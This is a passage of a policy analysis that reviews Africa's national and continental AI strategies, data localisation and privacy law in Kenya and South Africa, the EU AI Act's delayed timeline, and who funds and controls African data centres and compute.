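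The last column comes from *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), an academic article by two legal scholars. Some of these differences probably exist because a government can write, approve, publish and launch a document in different years, and each source may date it by a different step. Some sources also count drafts or treat a "policy" as a strategy. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* calls Kenya the 16th African country with a strategy, but by the OECD's dates it would be 13th or 14th.

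In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 13 of 32 African governments reported that they had launched AI strategies. Kenya's drafters, who cite the survey, could count only three national plans that were open to the public, those of Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius. An unpublished strategy is of little use to citizens who want to hold ministers to it.

The early adopters have since revised their strategies or begun to. Egypt's second edition covers 2025 to 2030 and ties performance indicators to targets after one, three and five years. It suggests sources of finance but gives no budget lines. Mauritius began work on a new strategy in July 2025, and the OECD expects the update in 2026. The Mauritian budget for 2025–2026 set aside 25 million rupees for AI in the public sector and announced a dedicated AI unit, seven years after the country's first strategy proposed a national AI council.

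South Africa is further behind in writing its strategy. It released a draft policy framework in October 2024 with twelve pillars, including ethics and safety, but the OECD still listed its strategy as under development in April 2026. The government has nevertheless spent money on AI research without a finished strategy.

### The continental strategy and the missing laws

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages governments to write national strategies, set up AI councils, and test systems before using them. It also proposes a regional ethics board and calls for an African charter on trustworthy AI.

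Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the main purpose of the African Union's AI strategy was to govern AI in Africa. African ministers had asked for a working group in 2019, but it first met in 2021 and little was heard from it afterwards. Most of the strategy was drafted between April and July 2024, just before the United Nations finished negotiating its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks.

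This origin helps explain why the AU strategy leaves much of the work to national governments. It points them to foreign examples such as the EU AI Act and an AI law that Canada never enacted. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that countries will copy rules designed for other places, a risk Adams had raised two years before the strategy. Their main example is Ethiopia's draft AI law, which largely follows the EU's approach of regulating by level of risk.

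Their larger complaint is that African strategies rarely become law. They name only Morocco and Ethiopia as countries with proposed AI legislation, and Morocco drafted its bill without writing a strategy first. Their list is slightly too narrow, since Onunwa and Shehu also report a draft AI bill in Kenya. Their conclusion would hold even with a few more bills, because none of these countries had passed a general AI law when the two assessments appeared.

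The EU published its first AI strategy in 2018 and its AI Act came into force in 2024, so it may be too early to fault countries that adopted a strategy in 2023 or later for not yet passing AI laws. Mauritius has had longer, but by late 2025 its only AI-specific law was a set of 2021 rules for automated investment advice, which suggests that a strategy does not lead to legislation by itself.

The OECD also questions whether every country needs a separate AI law soon. Most already have data protection, consumer and cybersecurity laws, and where regulators lack staff and expertise, enforcing these may achieve more than creating a new institution. The argument is sensible for many of the harms Adams describes. For example, a ministry could use a privacy law to act against the misuse of fingerprint data. The argument is less convincing for police facial recognition, because privacy laws often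 make exceptions for the police. It is also less convincing for click work, which needs changes to labour law.

A law can also create a poor regulator. Ethiopia's AI institute develops and sells AI products and drafts national AI policy. It also has a mandate to regulate private research and development, so it could end up supervising its own competitors.

### Scoring twenty countries

Onunwa and Shehu tried to measure how far governments had moved from writing strategies to carrying them out. Their twelve criteria fall into four groups of three:

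- **Policy design:** a finished strategy, specific plans and a responsible institution.
- **Implementation:** a budget, public participation and projects under way.
- **Accountability:** a legal framework, ethics and monitoring.
- **External engagement:** regional work, international work and foreign investment in AI.

Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 out of 24 points, followed by Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa with 19. Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia scored 18, Ghana 17 and Rwanda 16. The weaknesses listed in the assessment include missing budgets, laws and monitoring, and ethical principles that rarely led to binding rules.

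Some plans did have budgets. Senegal costed its programme at 26 billion CFA francs, about $46 million, for 2024 to 2028. Ethiopia gave its AI institute 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million, in the 2025 federal budget. Both sums are far smaller than Kenya's headline figure, but Ethiopia actually allocated its money.

The findings about common weaknesses are more useful than the ranking. South Africa's unfinished framework scored three points more than Rwanda's adopted policy, partly because the assessment also gives credit for workshops, summits and spending outside the strategy. Some of the evidence for the scores comes from posts on Instagram and LinkedIn. Egypt reached the top of the ranking despite two of the common weaknesses, the lack of clear budget lines and of a binding AI law.

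The index also counts foreign investment as a sign of maturity. A data centre financed from abroad can help a country carry out its strategy, but it can also make the country more dependent on the company that owns it. The index has no criterion for contract terms, so a government could gain points for the kind of deal that Adams warned about.

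## Data, infrastructure and European law: what the brief recommends

### Public data and data localisation

Adams wants governments to supply some of the local data that African developers need. She notes that sub-Saharan Africa was far behind other regions in the Open Data Barometer, which compares how openly governments publish their data. She therefore welcomes the plans for public data in the Egyptian and Rwandan documents and the African Union's Data Policy Framework of February 2022.

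Several governments also wanted data localisation, a legal requirement to store data, or a copy of them, inside the country. Adams fairly presents the economic case, which is that data kept in the country are easier for local groups to access, and that many foreign digital firms earn money in Africa without renting an office or hiring anyone there. She worries that localisation can also help to legalise mass surveillance. She doesn't explain how, but the likely reason is that security agencies can get data more easily from a server in the country than from one abroad.

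The South African government (2021) made a fuller case for localisation in its draft data and cloud policy. Most of the world's data centres were in North America, Europe and Asia, so most African data sat abroad or on foreign companies' machines in Africa. Those companies offered free services, collected data in return and sold it for advertising. It was also hard to tax companies with no physical presence in South Africa.

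These are reasonable complaints, but requiring companies to store data locally would resolve few of them. A company still controls the data it stores on a server in Johannesburg, and a local start-up has no more right to read it than before. Taxing a company without a local office requires a change in tax law. Localisation is more useful for creating demand for local data centres and giving courts and police access to evidence, though that access is dangerous where courts are weak.

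Adams gets both of her legal examples partly wrong. She writes that Kenya's data protection law requires a local copy of all personal data that leave the country, but the *Data Protection Act* (2019) contains no such general rule. A company may transfer data abroad if it has shown the regulator that it has suitable safeguards, or if it needs the transfer for certain purposes, such as carrying out a contract. For sensitive data it also needs the person's consent. Section 50 lets the minister require certain kinds of processing to take place in Kenya, to protect the state's strategic interests or revenue.

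The minister used this power in Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* of 2021, which require anyone who processes personal data for certain state interests to use a server in Kenya or keep at least one copy there. These interests include civil registration, elections, public finance, basic education, and primary and secondary health care. The rule is much narrower than one covering "all personal data", but it still applies to the school and hospital records that many AI developers would want.

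*Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, a Kenyan government web page, contains the same mistake as Adams's account, describing a general duty to keep a copy. Her fear of surveillance is better supported by another part of the Act, which exempts processing from most of the Act's rules when it is necessary for national security or the public interest.

Adams writes that South Africa's draft policy required a local copy of all data generated in the country. The draft called for a copy of citizens' data sent abroad, for use in law enforcement, and for data classed as critical information infrastructure to stay in the country. ENSafrica, a law firm, asked whether the copying clause covered every item of citizen data and who would pay to bring the copies back.

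The draft was more radical on ownership than on storage. It declared that data generated in South Africa belonged to the country, wherever the technology company was based, but left personal information to the existing privacy law. The state would also co-own data about natural resources. ASSAf's *Call for Comment/Input on The Draft Data and Cloud Policy* (2021), a notice from the national science academy, reported many concerns about co-ownership.

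The government dropped most of this. In its final policy of 31 May 2024, the South African government (2024) requires local storage only for its own data that bear on national security and sovereignty. The law firm Baker McKenzie's guide, *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*, also records this change. The government now warns that restrictions on data flows can hurt multinationals that bring investment and jobs. For local developers, it plans to open up its own data and make some private companies' data available to start-ups. If carried out, these plans would help the developers Adams has in mind more than a storage rule would.

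### The GDPR

Adams uses the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to show how European rules can bind Africans who had no part in writing them. Companies can generally send personal data out of the EU only if the receiving country offers comparable protection or the recipient accepts similar duties in writing.

She writes that any African organisation handling Europeans' data must comply, but the law covers organisations outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Nairobi clinic that treats a German tourist would not normally fall under it, but a Kenyan company that sells an app to customers in Germany would.

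Adams warns that a small start-up may be unable to afford or obtain the security technology that the GDPR requires, and could then lose access to international markets. She adds that the law was already affecting the exchange of research data between Europe and Africa. Both effects are plausible, but she names no company that gave up on the European market and does not estimate compliance costs.

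She also objects that it is unfair for an African company to have to protect its European customers' data better than its African customers' data, which may happen because the GDPR is stricter than most African privacy laws. In Kenya, the gap is clearest in the penalties. Companies must report serious data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, as under the GDPR, but the regulator can fine them at most five million shillings (less than $40,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

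These objections conflict. An African government can close the gap in protection by raising its own standards, but start-ups would then face the higher costs at home as well. Adams doesn't say which she would prioritise. One compromise is to base duties on the amount and sensitivity of the data a company holds. Kenya's regulator already has to consider both when deciding who must register.

Adams also writes that Kenyan and South African law covers only data processing within each country. She is wrong about Kenya, whose Act also applies to companies abroad that process the data of people located in Kenya. However, the fines may be too small to deter a large foreign platform.

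She is more accurate about South Africa. The country's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013) applies to organisations domiciled there, and to foreign ones only if they use equipment in the country to do more than forward data. Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide*, a legal reference work, concludes that the Act has no extraterritorial application. The Act's reach is open to argument, since a court might have to decide whether a user's own phone counts as equipment. Coetzee (2024) interprets the provision in a law journal article.

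### The EU AI Act and policy transfer

The EU AI Act was still a proposal when Adams wrote the brief. She considers it a useful start on protecting human rights and democracy, because it places stricter duties on riskier systems. But her account of those duties is muddled. She writes that less risky technologies need social impact assessments, riskier ones need independent audits, and the EU bans "high-risk" systems such as live biometrics in many circumstances.

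Both the proposal and the adopted law separate banned systems from high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and police use of live biometric identification in public places. High-risk systems are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. Some less risky systems are subject only to transparency rules, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated.

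Adams's main criticism is that a law built around individual rights, such as privacy and free expression, can neglect social and economic rights. She also thinks classifying AI systems by risk may miss slower harms, including damage to indigenous knowledge and the environment, and bad conditions in click and gig work.

The Act's high-risk list addresses part of this criticism. It includes software for hiring and managing workers, for decisions about education, and for some decisions about credit and public services. An app that manages drivers, or an automated check on people applying for grants, could count as high-risk in Europe. The Act does much less for click workers, because it classifies a system by its use, regardless of how much the people who labelled its training data were paid.

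The Act became law in 2024, but its high-risk rules still don't apply. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026. Most other rules have applied since August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

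One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards companies would use to show compliance, and published one of these standards only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time.

The delay strengthens Adams's case against policy transfer, in which one country adopts rules designed elsewhere. She argues that rules written for Europe may not address the problems of African developers, who have less data, less reliable electricity and fewer powerful computers. Europe's experience shows that a risk-based law also needs technical standards and national regulators, which even the EU struggled to put in place on time. A country that copied the high-risk rules in 2025 would have adopted them before they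 had been tried in Europe.

APRI had published a similar warning six months before the brief. In *Europe's Digital Strategy in Africa*, Iyer (2021), who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, also opposes copying EU rules, partly for fear that they stifle innovation. Adams, by contrast, fears that European law leaves out important harms. Iyer's example is mobile money, which 72% of Kenyans used but only 3% of Nigerians, whose central bank had regulated it more heavily. Other differences between the two countries may explain some of this gap, and the rules were Nigerian, not European.

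Iyer's point about authoritarian governments is stronger. Some have used regulation to censor platforms and tax social media, so a law that lets a regulator block dangerous AI could also help a government block its critics.

### The six recommendations

Adams ends with six recommendations:

| Recommendation | Who would act | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | African governments | Wider internet access, an end to shutdowns, better data governance, European investment |
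| Regional cooperation | Governments acting together | Common rules and taxes for foreign technology firms, agreements to share public data |
| Skills | Governments, by implication | Training for officials and workers, support for women, easier entry for African data scientists |
| Community participation and beneficiation | Nobody named | A say for communities in AI projects, and dividends for those whose data developers use |
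| African values in AI ethics | Nobody named | Ethical standards that stress education, community benefit, minorities and local knowledge |
| Development aid | Donors and other funders | Money for inclusive infrastructure and long-term skills in AI governance |

The brief gives no cost estimate or deadline for any of its six recommendations. Adams lists infrastructure first but doesn't rank them, and she asks for "every effort" on both infrastructure and community participation. The brief would therefore be of little help to a finance minister who could afford only one recommendation.

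In her infrastructure advice, Adams wants policies that prevent "local actors" from shutting down the internet, but governments usually order the shutdowns themselves. Her own brief gives the example of Nigeria's Twitter ban. A court or an independent regulator would be better placed to stop a shutdown than the ministry she is advising.

Regional cooperation makes sense because countries can bargain with a multinational more effectively together than alone. Adams suggests using the e-commerce protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area to let countries share data. But data localisation makes this harder, since a developer in Kigali can't easily combine health records from five countries if each requires its records to stay within its borders. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, find that strict data sovereignty laws already fragment cooperation within Africa.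 Governments have also been slow to join common agreements. Iyer notes that only 8 of 54 countries had ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection by late 2021.

Adams objects that retraining schemes ignore women's housework. This matters more because, by her account, women hold most of the low-skilled, repetitive jobs that automation threatens. She cites South Africa's 2019 White Paper on Science, Technology and Innovation as a policy that overlooks this. But her own recommendation, to include more women in science and in decisions about AI, doesn't solve the problem, because it would mainly help women who already have an education. A cleaner who loses her job would need childcare, paid study time or evening classes, and the brief mentions none of them.

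More training programmes may not be enough. The South African government found in 2024 that many organisations already ran digital skills programmes without closing the skills gap. It wants to coordinate these programmes and teach digital skills in schools. It also has to compete with private companies for the specialists who run data centres.

The brief's most original proposal is beneficiation, Adams's term for dividends to communities whose data go into an AI system. In mining, the word usually means processing minerals before export so that more of their value stays in the country. Adams doesn't explain how to calculate the dividends, who would pay them or who would speak for the community. The idea would work best where developers collect data from a known group under a contract, for example recordings of a minority language. It would be much harder to apply to text from the open internet,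 where a developer may not know who wrote what. Adams would also put the principle in national ethics guidelines, which normally don't create a legal right to payment.

Adams's proposal on African values is similarly hard to apply. Digital literacy, retraining and access to infrastructure are sensible policy goals, but a developer couldn't use them to check whether a system was ethical. Protection for minorities and respect for different forms of knowledge come closer to a standard, though she doesn't connect either to a specific African ethical tradition.

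### Global Gateway and sovereignty

Adams's advice on foreign investment is in tension with her advice on independence. She calls the Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investment abroad, a "crucial mechanism" for equal access to digital infrastructure. The EU had announced €150 billion for Africa, part of it for cables, cloud services and data infrastructure. Yet she ends the brief by insisting that African states should keep their sovereignty over AI governance, without saying how they should protect it from an investor whose laws also influence rules abroad.

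Iyer was more sceptical about where European money goes. Under an earlier EU investment plan, the European Commission signed guarantee agreements with six European institutions, including the European Investment Bank and Germany's KfW. This added to concerns that European bodies benefited more than African entrepreneurs. But a European bank may lend the money on to African firms, and Iyer gives no figures for the final recipients, so the agreements alone don't show who benefited more.

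Iyer nevertheless wants more European investment. At the end of 2018, Africa had received only 2.7% of the money that EU residents had invested abroad, although the EU was its largest partner for trade in goods. Iyer would combine this investment with laws that Africans write themselves. That could resolve the tension in Adams's brief, but only if the investment doesn't require Africans to adopt European rules. By Iyer's account, the EU had until then put most of its digital effort in Africa into exporting regulations and soft skills.

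The investment has also been slow to arrive. Teevan, Karaki and Pearson, of the think tank ECDPM, conclude that complicated financing and slow spending on strategic infrastructure hamper the EU's digital partnership with Kenya. *Zeros and wins*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the EU must make African partners a better offer if it wants to compete with the United States and China.

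*Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026) describes African governments that want more suppliers and more local value, while China, the United States, South Korea and India compete for their markets. This competition makes it easier to follow Okolo's advice and spread contracts across several partners, which may do more for sovereignty than a statement of principle.

### Who controls African compute

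To train advanced AI, African developers need compute, meaning the processors and data centres that train and run AI models, as well as better internet access. Manouan and colleagues find that the large cloud companies have concentrated their African data centres in South Africa, and that the newest chips are scarce or perhaps missing there. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity from a reliable grid, which makes it harder to build data centres elsewhere.

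Renting computers abroad usually requires a bank card, but only about 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, and few cloud providers accept mobile money. Most charge in dollars, so the price rises whenever the local currency falls. Data also take longer to travel, with a median round trip of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The delay matters for a voice assistant but hardly at all for training a model.

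Getting cloud companies to accept mobile money would be much cheaper than building a data centre, and could help a student in Accra sooner. Manouan and colleagues recommend a mix of local machines and rented cloud services, which is more practical than expecting every country to build its own data centre.

Local data centres don't guarantee local control either. In *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026) examined 46 African projects publicly announced from 2019 to 2025, worth $12.7 billion. The projects cluster in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt, and global data centre operators, large technology firms and development banks dominate the investment. Capital and physical infrastructure account for 73% of the funding, but a few global technology firms control the compute. Hung and colleagues conclude that a country needs infrastructure to govern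 AI well, but that infrastructure alone is not enough.

This is a serious problem for Adams's advice because she expects infrastructure to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A country can host a data centre and still have no say over who uses its chips or what they pay. The totals come from announcements, so they don't show how much companies have built, but the pattern of ownership is a warning for governments that are still negotiating.

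South Africa has already backed away from the obvious alternative, state ownership. Its final cloud policy drops the draft's plan for a single government-owned data centre, according to *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres* (Ndlovu, 2024). The government feared that the costs of building and running such centres would turn them into "white elephants". It now plans to buy cloud services through its IT agency, which will negotiate and monitor the contracts. It also bars data centres from heritage sites and land set aside for land reform, and requires operators to have backup power and water. A government could use the same contracts and permits to reserve computing time for local universities and start-ups, which would give them access to chips that the state can't afford to own.
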